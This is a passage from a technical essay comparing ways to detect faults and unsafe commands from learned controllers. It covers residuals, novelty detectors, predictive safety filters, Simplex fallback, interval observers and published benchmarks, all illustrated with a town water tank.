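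Two faults can also cancel each other. Bartyś (2021), in *Fault compensation effect in fault detection and isolation*, analyses a tank whose model calculates the outflow from the level. A leak lets out more water than the model predicts, and a partly blocked outlet lets out less. If the leak is at the height of the outlet and water flows through both openings in the same way, the residual is zero whenever the leak and the blockage have the same area. Bartyś calls this compensation and distinguishes it from masking, in which the control loop corrects for the fault. He considers compensation fairly improbable, and shows that a meter on the outflow gives each fault its own residual. The town tank has such a meter, but its residual is still zero if, for example, the pump falls short by 0.01 and the outflow meter reads 0.01 too high.

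The detector should also take its readings from the same feed as the controller. Suppose the gauge is sound but its link to the controller fails, so that the controller receives 1.8 m while the detector receives the true 3.0 m. The controller then sends bad commands to a healthy plant, but the balance holds at every step, so the residual does not show the fault. Late readings cause a related problem, because an old reading is plausible in itself, and Mittag and colleagues found them hard to detect. If the tank's gauge reports ten minutes late, the residual stays near zero as long as the flows are steady. If the draw then rises by 0.1 before the pump responds, the balance predicts a fall that the gauge does not yet show, and the residual is +60 mm a minute until the gauge shows the fall.

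Novelty detectors can respond to false readings when they have learned how the measurements relate to one another. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework in which AI agents operate a chemical process, uses principal component analysis, a linear method that learns which combinations of measurements normally occur together. It calculates one number for how far a sample departs from those relations and another for how unusual the values are within them. In a test with a biased pressure sensor, which began at 15 minutes, the first number rose early. The larger rise in the second came only at about 47 minutes, after the false reading had affected how the controllers ran the process. The early signal resembles a residual, except that the relation is learned from data. The same monitor took 8.5 minutes to confirm a failing valve, because the pressure first had to deviate far enough.

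When the tank's gauge drifts, a novelty detector that takes one minute of data at a time receives a level of 3 metres, a draw of 0.20 and a command of 0.2017. This input never looks unusual, even while the tank is overflowing.

### A bad command to a healthy tank

Suppose that every component works and the fault lies in the controller's rule, as on the night of the fire, when the town draws 0.5 and the network commands 0.3. The residual contains only gauge noise for the 25 minutes that the tank takes to empty, and it may stay near zero afterwards. Once the tank is dry, the pipe can carry only the 0.3 that the pump delivers, so the outflow meter reads 0.3 and the balance correctly predicts that the level will stay at zero. A meter in a half-empty pipe may misread and produce a residual, but by then the firefighters will already be short of water.

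Overflow does leave a trace in the residual, because no meter measures the spilled water. With the level at 3.9 m, a draw of 0.2 and a command of 0.4, the balance predicts 4.02 m a minute later, but the gauge stops at 4.00. This first residual of −20 mm is just inside the 3σ threshold. The next, at −120 mm, is well outside it, but by then the tank has been overflowing for about a minute. The model assumes that the tank has no rim, and this error appears in the residual only after the controller has driven the level to the rim.

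In other plants, the residual may give earlier warning. Engineers often linearise a nonlinear model around a single operating point, and the linear model gradually loses accuracy as the plant moves away from that point. A linear aircraft model for level flight becomes inaccurate as the wing approaches a stall. If a learned autopilot pulled the nose up too far, the residual would probably grow before control was lost. However, it would grow because the model is accurate only near level flight, so the same model would also raise alarms during safe manoeuvres far from level flight.

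Novelty detectors do better here, but only if the bad command, or something that accompanies it, is unusual. The draw of 0.5 during the fire is unusual, and so is a command of 0.4 from a controller that never exceeded 0.3 in training. A small persistent error is harder to detect. If the network commands 0.205 whenever the town draws 0.200, the level rises by 3 mm a minute and the tank overflows after five and a half hours. For most of that time the level, draw and command are all ordinary, and the residual is near zero. The cheapest protection is a float switch at 3.5 m, which would trip more than two and a half hours before the overflow.

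Learned dynamics models share this limit with physical ones. Mittag and colleagues point out that such models cannot reveal a controller that has taken the system into unfamiliar states where each step remains predictable. As a remedy, they tested a score for how far each state-command pair lies from those in normal operation, but adding it to their main detector did not help. However, every test corrupted the sensors, actuators or dynamics, and none paired a sound plant with a bad controller, so the result is little evidence about whether the remedy works for this kind of failure.

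### An unfamiliar state that the controller handles

Suppose instead that the network extrapolates well on the night of the fire and commands 0.5, and the level stays at 3 metres. As long as the pump delivers 0.5, the residual correctly stays near zero. A novelty detector raises an alarm because it has no record of a draw of 0.5, but that alarm is false as a sign of controller failure.

The two detectors also give these outputs when the network commands 0.3 and the tank empties. An operator who knows only that the novelty detector has raised an alarm and the residual has stayed small can't tell the two nights apart. The difference is whether inflow matches outflow. The balance contains both numbers, so the plant model could forecast where a command will take the level, but a residual compares the model's prediction only with what has already happened.

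The table compares the cases for the tank. It assumes that the novelty detector receives the level, draw and command for one minute at a time.

| Situation | Tank example | Residual | Novelty detector | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed plant or actuator | Pump delivers 80 per cent of each command; draw 0.20 | −30 mm every minute | No alarm while the level holds | Steady level until the draw exceeds what the pump can deliver |
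| False reading, sudden | Gauge begins to read 1.2 m too low | −1,200 mm once, then near zero until the tank overflows | Alarm while a reading near 1.8 m is unusual | Overflow |
| False reading, gradual | Gauge drifts down by 1 mm a minute | −1 mm every minute, like a small leak | No alarm | Overflow after about 17 hours |
| Bad command, unfamiliar state | Draw 0.5, command 0.3 | Near zero | Alarm | Empty tank after 25 minutes |
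| Bad command, familiar state | Draw 0.200, command 0.205 | Near zero until the tank overflows, then −3 mm every minute | No alarm until the level is unusually high | Overflow after five and a half hours |
| Unfamiliar state, good command | Draw 0.5, command 0.5 | Near zero | Alarm | Steady level |

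## Can a plant model catch a bad command before the plant responds?

A residual stays small when a healthy tank carries out a bad command, but engineers can also use the same mass balance to predict the tank's level in a minute, ten minutes or an hour from the present level, the metered draw and the command the controller is about to send. They can then compare the predicted levels with the rim before any water moves. Unlike a residual, this check needs a level limit, because the mass balance alone can't determine whether a level such as 4 metres is acceptable.

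### Minutes until overflow

Suppose the gauge reads 3.5 m, the town draws 0.20 cubic metres a second, and the controller commands an inflow of 0.25. The net inflow is 0.05, so the level rises by 3 cm a minute and reaches the rim in 16.7 minutes.

If the commanded inflow and the metered draw are together off by up to 0.004, the net inflow is between 0.046 and 0.054, and the overflow occurs after 15.4 to 18.1 minutes. A 5 mm gauge error shifts the forecast by only ten seconds because it is added once. The flow error accumulates every minute, reaching up to 2.4 mm after one minute, 24 mm after ten and 144 mm after an hour. In a one-minute residual, the 2.4 mm error is hidden by the usual scatter of 7 mm, so a model that is accurate enough for residuals can be too inaccurate for long forecasts.

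Flow error affects forecasts of slow failures most. If the network commands 0.205 against a draw of 0.200, the tank overflows after five and a half hours, but with the same flow error, the overflow time forecast at 3 metres ranges from 3 to 28 hours. An alarm would have to use the earliest of those times, so it would often sound when the controller is working correctly.

The forecast does best on the night of the fire, when neither the residual nor the novelty detector distinguishes a bad command from a good one. Within the first minute, the forecast predicts that a command of 0.3 will empty the tank in 25 minutes and a command of 0.5 will keep the level steady.

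Sensor errors and worn parts make the forecast wrong, though. If the gauge reads 1.2 m too low, a tank at 3.5 m appears to have 1.7 m of room, and the forecast gives 57 minutes until overflow instead of 17. If the pump delivers only 80 per cent of its command, the forecast predicts an overflow while the level stays constant. Both faults disturb the residual, so a residual that stays near zero is some evidence that the forecast is reliable.

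The calculation also assumes that the controller will keep sending the same command. At 2.5 m, a net inflow of 0.05 would cause an overflow in 50 minutes, but a sound controller will ease off at 3 m. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by testing whether the plant could still return to safety after the proposed command.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A predictive safety filter sits between the learned controller and the actuator and makes that test at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, state it as an optimisation problem. The filter takes the proposed command u_L and the measured state x(0), and searches for a plan of N commands that solves

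minimise |u(0) − u_L|

subject to x(i+1) = f(x(i), u(i)), with every x(i) and u(i) inside its limits and x(N) in the terminal safe set.

Here f is the plant model. The terminal safe set is a range of states in which a known, simple rule keeps the plant safe indefinitely. For the tank, it might be any level between 1 and 3.5 m, with the rule of setting the command equal to the draw. This works only if the pump can match every draw the town will ever make. The filter sends the first command of the plan to the pump, discards the rest and solves the problem again a minute later.

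At 3.9 m, with a draw of 0.20 and a proposed command of 0.40, the next level would be 4.02 m, which is above the rim. The nearest command that avoids an overflow is 0.367, which fills the tank exactly to the rim. The rest of the plan would turn the pump off and bring the level back below 3.5 m within five minutes. A minute later, with the tank full, the filter allows a command of at most 0.20.

For the tank at 3.5 m with a net inflow of 0.05, the filter would do nothing for 16 minutes, because the overflow could still be prevented easily. In the 17th minute it would reduce the command from 0.25 to 0.233. The filter prevents the overflow but gives no early warning, so operators who want to know that the controller is failing should log how often the filter changes a command.

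When no full-length plan exists, the filter follows the rest of its last successful plan, which still ends in the terminal safe set, and switches to the simple rule once the plant reaches that set. If the model is perfect, the plant never breaks a limit.

With an imperfect model, the plan needs margins, and these can swallow the whole operating range. Suppose the town's draw may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3 during the next hour. A fixed command of 0.2 could then leave the level 3.6 m too high or too low, so no fixed plan is safe. But the filter will revise its command every minute, and if each command corrects the previous minute's miss, the level strays by no more than about 12 cm. Wabersich and Zeilinger use this ability to correct when they tighten the limits. At step i of the plan, every limit shrinks by the fraction

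ε_i = ε (1 − √ρ^i) / (1 − √ρ)

where ε reflects the size of the model error and ρ, between 0 and 1, is lower for plants that return to their planned path faster.

They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright without passing 185 degrees, with ε at 0.02, ρ at 0.99 and a plan of 20 steps. These values reduce the angle limit to about 181 degrees one step ahead and to about 118 degrees 19 steps ahead. The pendulum could still reach the top because only the first command of each plan takes effect. With a plan of 58 steps, the formula would leave no permitted states. They learned the model by regression on polynomial terms and refitted it after each attempt. After eight attempts the pendulum stood upright without having broken a limit, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learning controller broke the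 limits.

They guarantee that for any tightening there is some model error small enough for the plant to stay safe with the chosen probability, but not that a given model is that accurate. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that minor deviations from the assumed model can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to states where the original filter works.

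Most filters use equations from physics or Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that attach error bars to their predictions, according to Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, replaces these with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained to predict the same next state. Where the networks disagree, there was probably too little training data, and the filter rejects any plan that passes through such a region. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a drone with 12 state variables, each repeated with eight random seeds, the controllers learned as well as unfiltered ones and broke fewer limits than under an earlier filter built on neural networks. However, the filter they ran omitted parts of the method that its safety proof requires, and its computations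 were too slow for real hardware. The filter also shared its model with the learning controller, so an error in that model could cause mistakes in both.

If a learned model's training data contain no draw above 0.3, its ensemble's predictions would probably differ widely at the 0.5 draw on the night of the fire, and the filter would reject every plan, including the right one.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

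Another method, the Simplex architecture, leaves the learned controller's commands alone until the plant nears danger, then replaces that controller with a simpler one. Lui Sha described it in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. It consists of an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) explains that the combined system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the high-performance one.

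As *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the simple controller only has to maintain or restore safety. For the tank, it could turn the pump off when the level is too high and run it at full power when the level is too low.

The difficult part is deciding where to switch. Suppose the pump can deliver at most 0.5 and the town may briefly draw nothing. The level can then rise by 30 cm between two readings. Subtracting this rise and 15 mm for gauge error from the height of the rim gives a boundary of 3.685 m. If the reading is below this boundary, no command can overflow the tank before the next reading. The proof relies only on conservation of water, the pump's capacity and a working gauge, so it holds even if the pump delivers a different flow from the one commanded, provided that it stops when commanded to. The drawback is that the learned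 controller can never use the top 30 cm of the tank.

Real-time reachability recovers much of that space. At each step, the monitor calculates every state the plant could reach next, given the actual command and draw. With a command of 0.25, a draw of 0.20 and a flow error of 0.004, it can wait until the gauge reads 3.95 m. But the calculation now assumes that the pump delivers what the controller commanded, and that assumption is the weaker half of the plant model.

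Calculating the boundary takes more mathematics for plants with momentum. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a neural controller on a real Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that turns horizontally. They used a physical model to calculate the simple controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it brings the pole back to balance. The calculation uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step under the simple controller. If it falls everywhere inside some ellipsoid around the balance point, the pole recovers from any state in the ellipsoid, and the monitor switches to the simple controller at its edge. For their second test, a rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they found it difficult to write equations that covered every dangerous situation,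 so they set limits on speed and distance to obstacles by hand. They report that the fallback prevented failures caused by the network in both systems.

They also warn that two controllers taking turns can destabilise a plant that each could control alone. One remedy is to switch back at a different point, for example by returning the tank to the learned controller only once the level is below 3.5 m. A backup can also be safe but not very useful. If the town draws no water, the tank's backup turns the pump off at 3.95 m and the level stays there until morning. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing designs set no deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory and do not try to maximise the safe operating region.

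During the fire, the backup keeps the tank from running dry but leaves the town no reserve, because the limit was incomplete. The tank's lower boundary, calculated in the same way, is 0.315 m, so the learned controller keeps control for 23 minutes while the level falls from 3 m to 0.24 m. The backup then runs the pump at 0.5 and holds the level. If the engineers wanted to keep 1.5 m for firefighting, they had to set that as a limit before the fire.

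It is often hard to choose the limit at which a monitor should take over. He, Schumann and Yu's *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, using camera images to estimate its distance from the runway centreline. In a flight simulator, almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50. A monitor set to 30 feet would take over on nearly every run, while a generous limit might let an aircraft leave the runway. Their monitor used logical rules and a statistical model fitted to simulator runs, with no physical model of the aircraft.

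Engineers value Simplex partly because a spare copy of a network offers little protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share the same design faults, whereas two different algorithms are less likely to fail together. It also describes Neural Simplex, a variant that passes some information from the safe controller to the complex one to reduce unnecessary handovers. *GURU* (2026) reports that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, which favors using physics for the safe controller.

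### Bounding a loop that contains a neural network

A safety filter and a Simplex monitor both allow for a network that might send anything. If engineers have the network's weights, they can calculate what it will send. An interval observer does this while the plant runs. In place of a single estimate of the state, it carries a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain the true value, provided that the noise and disturbances stay within stated bounds. For the tank, the upper bound in metres is

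upper(k+1) = (1 − K) upper(k) + K (reading + 0.015) + 0.6 (highest command − draw + 0.004)

and the lower bound has the same form, with the lowest command and the error terms subtracted. The gain K must lie between 0 and 1. Otherwise 1 − K is negative, and a high upper bound would push the next one down, possibly below the true level.

*Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (Xiang, 2021) computes upper and lower bounds on the command from the network itself, using two auxiliary networks built by separating the positive weights from the negative ones. For the upper bound, positive weights multiply the highest possible inputs and negative weights multiply the lowest. This takes hardly more work than running the network. By contrast, a full offline verification of some properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network took more than 100 hours.

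However, the bounds can be loose. Suppose two neurons both output the level, which is known to lie between 3.0 and 3.1 m, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but the auxiliary networks give a range from −0.1 to 0.1 because they pair the highest value of one neuron with the lowest value of the other.

*Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems* (Lan, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) removes this slack for networks whose neurons either pass on a positive input or output zero. The method gives each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, and an optimisation program then finds the network's exact highest and lowest output. In a simulation of a car keeping its distance from the one ahead, this took an average of 0.006 seconds per step, and the sampling interval was 0.1 seconds. But the network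 had only ten neurons in each hidden layer, and each added neuron can double the number of on-off combinations.

Their observer supports several checks, which detect different failures. One compares the actual command with the network's bounds. When they added an oscillating error of up to 0.3 to the command, this check detected it with their tight bounds but not with Xiang's looser bounds. With either set of bounds, the check missed an error of up to 5 metres in the reported position of the car ahead, because the network barely changed its command. Another check caught that error because the measured gap between the cars had left its predicted interval.

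Neither check can detect a bad rule, because the bounds come from the same network as the command. At a reading of 3.9 m and a draw of 0.20, a network that wrongly commands 0.40 has bounds around 0.40. The remaining check detects the error by comparing the predicted state with the safe range. With K = 1 and a command of exactly 0.40, the next level lies between 4.003 and 4.037 m, so an overflow is certain a minute before it happens.

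If only part of the interval is outside the safe range, the plant may be unsafe or the bounds may be too coarse, as Lan and colleagues note. A rule that blocked every such command would block some good ones. Lan and colleagues' method also warns only one step ahead, which for the car is a tenth of a second, or 3 metres at its set speed of 30 metres a second. The simulated car followed the physical model exactly, so the test is little evidence of how the method would work on a car with worn brakes. In *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced the neurons with quadratic inequalities, which makes standard control theory easier to apply. They tested the result on simulated steering, again with a physical model.

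### When a plan agrees with the model

Some learned controllers, especially for robots, propose a short sequence of commands together with the predicted movement. A monitor can compare the two before anything moves. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) tested this on recordings of PushT, a task in which a circular pusher slides a block across a plane. The test used 700 unaltered windows, each with 32 commands covering 3.2 seconds, and 5,250 altered ones made by applying six kinds of edit at five strengths to 175 windows each. Some edits delayed, bent or compressed the pusher's path, and others reversed or shifted its commands.

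The model consisted of five neural networks, fitted to other recordings, that predicted the pusher's next position from its current position and the command. The score for a window was the largest disagreement between this prediction and the proposed path at any step, and it separated altered windows from unaltered ones with an AUROC of 0.982. Dividing each disagreement by the spread among the five networks lowered the AUROC to 0.972. Taking the maximum of that scaled score and two measures of how abruptly the positions and commands changed lowered it further, to 0.957. The measure of abrupt position changes had an AUROC of only 0.592 on its own.

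Or acknowledges that the design contributed much to the high figures. Every edit changed either the path or the commands but not both, which creates exactly the mismatch that the score measures. The results come from a single training run. Or did not measure false alarms at a fixed threshold on the test windows, and no controller acted on the alarms.

An altered window was also not necessarily harmful. In the tank, a plan that lists a command of 0.40 against a draw of 0.20 and a level that stays at 3.90 m would get a high score, because the level is inconsistent with the command. A plan with the same command and a level of 4.02 m would pass because it fits the water balance, and only a comparison with the rim would reject it.

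## Do residuals catch failures that novelty detectors miss?

In the town tank example, a residual detects a worn pump and a drifting gauge that a novelty detector misses. But the example is invented, its plant model is nearly exact, and its novelty detector uses only one minute of data at a time. Researchers have compared the two kinds of detector directly on simulated robots and games run by trained controllers, and on a simulated water network with altered readings. Residuals did better on average in both settings, but how much better depends heavily on the novelty detector used for comparison.

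### Early tests with trained controllers

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, trained a controller for each of seven simulated systems, including a cart that balances a pole and several walking robots. They recorded 10,000 normal runs of each system, then introduced changes partway through further runs. Half of the changes affected the sensors, for example by setting a reading to zero or letting it drift, and half affected the plant, through wind, altered gravity or weaker motors. Their detectors predicted the next readings from past readings and scored the error. The scores were therefore residuals from a learned model that did not use the controller's commands.

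Averaged over their four predictors, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.96 for the sensor changes, depending on the system, but only between 0.77 and 0.83 for the plant changes. A predictor that isn't given the controller's commands cannot compare them with what the plant did, which may explain part of the difference. About 10 per cent of healthy steps raised false alarms. That would mean 144 false alarms a day on the tank, and Danesh and Fern wrote that practical use would need a rate orders of magnitude lower. They also found that predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead, instead of one, made sensor drift easier to detect and a dead sensor harder. Detecting the tank's leak involves a similar trade-off, because a sum over several minutes reveals a small steady fault but delays the alarm for a large one.

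Tom Haider and colleagues added the command to the predictor in 2023. Their detector, PEDM, consists of several neural networks that each predict a range of next states from the current state and command. Its score is the smallest gap between any of these predictions and the actual next state. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for anomalies that such a detector would miss. They trained controllers with random noise present, then changed only how the noise at one step related to the noise at earlier steps, not its size. When they added this noise to the readings, PEDM's AUROC averaged 0.59, not far above chance.

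In the tank example, the gauge errors scatter by 5 mm and are independent from one minute to the next, so the residual scatters by 7.1 mm. If the errors stay the same size but each one carries over 95 per cent of the last, consecutive errors nearly cancel and the residual scatters by only 1.6 mm. An alarm triggered by large residuals would then sound less often than on a healthy tank.

Nasvytis and colleagues proposed DEXTER, a novelty detector with memory. It calculates many statistics over the last ten readings of each sensor and scores how easily random splits of the data separate these statistics from normal values. It beat PEDM on most of the time-correlated noise. On changes to the dynamics, such as a constant offset in the command or an altered body mass, DEXTER had the higher AUROC in nine of ten minor cases, and PEDM in nine of ten severe ones. PEDM needs only one prediction to detect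 a severe change, whereas DEXTER first has to fill its window with abnormal readings.

A much simpler novelty detector may also be good enough for some of these tests. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) report in *DEEDEE* that a detector using only a run's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data matched or beat current detectors on standard test sets, with about a six-hundredth of the computation. If so, many of the anomalies in those test sets must shift simple averages, which a worn pump does not do when the level stays steady.

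### Comparing each score with a healthy twin

Danesh and Fern, like Nasvytis and colleagues, compared scores from before and after a change within the same run. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026), Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew showed how this can mislead. They ran eight detectors on healthy flights of a simulated moon lander and labelled every step after step 166 as abnormal, although nothing had changed. One detector, which measures how quickly neighbouring trajectories drift apart, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on this nonexistent fault because its score tends to rise during a flight. Similarly, if the town's draw rises every evening and a detector's score rises with it, the detector will appear by nightfall to have caught a fault that engineers injected at noon, even if it responded only to the draw.

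The remedy was to run a second, undisturbed simulation from the same random seed and compare the two scores at the same step. The misleading detector's AUROC on genuine anomalies then fell from 0.90 to 0.54. PEDM's fell from 0.94 to 0.87, still the highest of the eight detectors, against 0.71 for an autoencoder. On a stuck actuator, however, the best detector was one that estimates how common each state is in normal flight. A lander whose engine ignores its commands soon reaches unusual positions, which a novelty detector can pick up.

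PEDM also raised alarms very late. To avoid false alarms, Mittag and colleagues set a strict threshold, the highest score on held-out healthy steps. When they made the lander's state change faster than normal, PEDM separated abnormal steps from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but its first alarm came on average 297 steps after the change, out of a possible 334. A detector that summarises the last few readings had an AUROC of 0.90 and raised an alarm after 27 steps.

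### Fifteen detectors on six systems

In the larger comparison, from November 2026, Mittag and colleagues ran fifteen detectors on six systems: the moon lander, a two-link pendulum called Acrobot, three walking robots (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid) and a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They trained ten controllers for each system and then froze them. They used separate healthy runs from each controller to fit the detectors, estimate how scores normally change during a run, set thresholds and test the detectors.

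They started from nine anomalies and kept for the main comparison only the four whose severity they could control in all six systems: random noise on the readings, readings that drop to zero, a sudden shift of all readings with more scatter, and a stuck actuator. They chose these before running any detector, so that the choice could not favour one. Each anomaly came in five strengths.

The simplest residual detector in the study is a single neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and command. Its score is the scaled prediction error. Two of the detectors it is compared with are standard novelty detectors. One is an autoencoder that takes only the current state. The other is the Mahalanobis distance, which applies the chi-square formula to the readings instead of the residuals, so it measures how far a state lies from the normal average.

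| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate when it catches 95 per cent of abnormal steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step prediction error | 0.911 | 0.240 | 11.8 |
| PEDM | 0.917 | 0.220 | 12.5 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.898 | 0.221 | 38.9 |
| State autoencoder | 0.861 | 0.329 | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.385 | 53.1 |

Prediction error has clearly shorter delays than the novelty detectors, but the delays are hard to interpret because every threshold lets about 5 per cent of healthy steps raise an alarm. On the tank, that would be 72 false alarms a day. A detector that raised alarms on 5 per cent of steps at random would produce its first after about 20 steps, so a delay of 11.8 steps is better than chance, but not by much. The novelty detectors' delays are longer partly because their false alarms come in clusters, with long gaps between them. The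 July results show how fast a residual detector is under a threshold strict enough for operators to tolerate.

The AUROC figures are more informative, and they vary widely between systems. On Acrobot, prediction error scored 0.905 and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.645. On Humanoid the two were nearly equal, at 0.958 and 0.959. The novelty detector that uses statistics of recent readings beat prediction error on five of the six systems. Its average is lower only because of Acrobot, where it scored 0.698. Even a healthy Acrobot swings through a wide range of angles and speeds, so few states look unusual. That may be why detecting failure there requires a model of how one state should lead to the next.

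The strongest evidence for residuals comes from anomalies that Mittag and colleagues could control only in some systems. When they scaled up every change of state on Acrobot, so that the plant responded too strongly, prediction error scored 0.868 and PEDM 0.948, while the autoencoder and the Mahalanobis distance were close to chance at 0.54. As with the tank's worn pump, each state is ordinary and only the step from one to the next is wrong. But on the same anomaly in Breakout, prediction error scored 0.833 and the Mahalanobis distance 0.835. Breakout's readings come from screen pixels, which a small network may predict less well than angles and speeds.

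Some anomalies were hard for every detector. With delayed readings, prediction error scored 0.688 on the moon lander, where the novelty detectors that look at single states were at chance. Prediction error was also at chance in Breakout, where the best of the fifteen detectors, a version of DEXTER that accumulates its scores over time, reached 0.720. When the Acrobot's response weakened only after one particular command, no detector exceeded 0.65. The equivalent for the tank would be a pump that falls short at a single speed, which shows up only while the controller uses that speed.

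Mittag and colleagues' own detector had the highest average in the main comparison, 0.958. It predicts the next state from the current one, also predicts backwards, and compares the two. The backward prediction added no measurable benefit. Most of the advantage came from averaging the score over 20 steps, which raised the AUROC by 0.040 at medium strength. Like summing the tank's residuals, this averaging helps with small faults that persist. The detector's lead over PEDM was largest for the weakest anomalies, where it scored 0.923 against PEDM's 0.827.

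### How much the command adds

Removing the command from this detector lowered its AUROC by only 0.010. That is surprising if residuals are useful because they compare the command with the plant's response. Mittag and colleagues suggest that their controllers nearly always send the same command in the same state, so a model that has the state can largely infer the command. The same is true of the tank on an ordinary night.

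A predictor that doesn't use the command as an input might catch a failure that a normal residual cannot. Suppose engineers fit one to the records of an earlier controller that held the tank's level steady, then install a network that commands 0.205 whenever the town draws 0.200. The water balance includes the command, so its residual stays near zero for the five and a half hours until the tank overflows. The predictor without the command predicts a constant level, so its residual is +3 mm every minute. The summed residual passes the 21.2 mm threshold after about eight minutes.

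This works because the predictor describes the plant and its usual controller together, so it reacts to a change in either. It would also react to a harmless change, such as an engineer retuning the controller, and the earlier controller's small corrections would add scatter. If the engineers fitted the predictor to the new network's records instead, it would learn the 3 mm rise as normal. Mittag and colleagues did not test the idea, because their abnormal runs used the same controllers that had produced the training data.

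### What these simulations leave out

None of the residuals in these studies comes from physics. A learned model's error can grow because the plant has stopped behaving as before or because the state lies outside the training data. The water balance's error grows only for the first reason, as long as the tank does not overflow. If the tank's gauge begins to read 1.2 m too low, the balance gives one large residual and then returns to normal. A learned model fitted to levels near 3 m might keep making errors at a reading of 1.8 m because that reading is new to it. Learned residuals may therefore detect shifted readings better than physical ones, but also raise more false alarms in states that are unfamiliar but safe. An AUROC of 0.911 for a learned model is thus weak evidence of how well a physical model would detect shifted readings or avoid false alarms.

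Mittag and colleagues also created three of the four core anomalies (the noise, the missing readings and the shift) by editing recorded data, so the controller never responded to them. Only the stuck actuator acted on a live simulation. Suppose an engineer takes a healthy night's log from the tank and subtracts 1.2 m from every level after midnight. The log shows a level of 1.8 m and a controller that still commands 0.20. With a real gauge fault, the controller would command 0.30 and overflow the tank. The edited log contains a mismatch between level and command that the real fault would not produce, and it omits the overflow. Noise that changes randomly at every step is also easier for a one-step predictor to detect, because it disrupts every prediction, whereas a constant offset disrupts only one prediction of the water balance.

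The most important gap is that the detectors were scored on how well they separated steps after the start of an anomaly from healthy steps, whatever the controller did next. A stuck actuator counted as a case to detect even if the controller coped with it perfectly. Mittag and colleagues defined the five anomaly strengths by how much the anomaly changed the data rather than by how much worse the controller performed.

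Danesh and Fern came a little closer, because they measured how well the controllers did under each anomaly. The cart's average score, for example, fell from 500 to between 405 and 448. But they did not check whether the alarms came in the runs that went badly. They also avoided changes that made a controller crash soon afterwards, because they considered such failures trivial to detect. That is sensible for testing early warning, but it means the results can't be used to work out how often an alarm precedes a failure.

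### The water-network competition

Water networks offer a test with physical models and a plant much like the town tank. *The Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 competition called BATADAL. Its network, C-Town, has 7 tanks, 11 pumps and 388 pipe junctions. A simulator produced hourly values for 43 variables, such as tank levels, pump flows and pressures. Seven teams received a year of normal data and about six months of data containing seven attacks, some of them labelled. They then had to find seven new attacks, lasting 407 hours in total, in three months of test data. Some attacks interfered with pumps or tank controls, and most also involved altered or replayed readings.

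Half of the competition score measures how early a detector raises its alarm during each attack. The other half is the average of the share of attack hours and the share of healthy hours that it classifies correctly. A detector that sounds all the time scores 0.75, so differences between high scores are larger than they look. F1 is stricter. It combines precision, the share of alarm hours that fall within an attack, with recall, the share of attack hours that have an alarm. It is 1 only if both are perfect, and constant alarm would give 0.33. Taormina and colleagues did not rank the teams by F1, but it can be calculated from the counts they published.

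| Method | Competition score | F1 | Hours of false alarm, out of 1,682 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydraulic simulation | 0.970 | 0.970 | 5 |
| Outlier tests, a neural network and principal component analysis | 0.949 | 0.881 | 69 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.927 | 0.906 | 5 |
| Neural networks that forecast tank levels | 0.894 | 0.889 | 45 |
| Checks of physical and operating rules, then an autoencoder | 0.802 | 0.538 | 541 |
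| Checks of control rules, data patterns and hydraulic relations | 0.773 | 0.483 | 14 |
| Classifier trained on labelled attacks | 0.534 | 0.422 | 195 |

The winners, Mashor Housh and Ziv Ohar, were the only team to use a complete physical model. They estimated customers' water use at every junction, ran a hydraulic simulation with those estimates, and compared its output with the reported readings. They then classified the differences, called residuals, as normal or abnormal.

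However, Taormina and colleagues point out that the teams received the same network model that generated the data. The winning entry therefore had almost no plant-model error apart from its demand estimates, whereas a real utility does not know the roughness of every pipe or the exact state of every valve. Demand was also regular and followed the same patterns in all three data sets, which probably helped a great deal, since 43 readings cannot determine the draw at 388 junctions without further assumptions.

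The rest of the ranking does not clearly favor physics either. Three methods that relied on data alone finished close behind the simulation. Two others that included physical checks finished fifth and sixth, one because it raised false alarms in about a third of the healthy hours and the other because it missed two thirds of the attack hours. With seven teams and one entry each, the teams' skill may matter as much as their methods.

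### Residuals written by a language model

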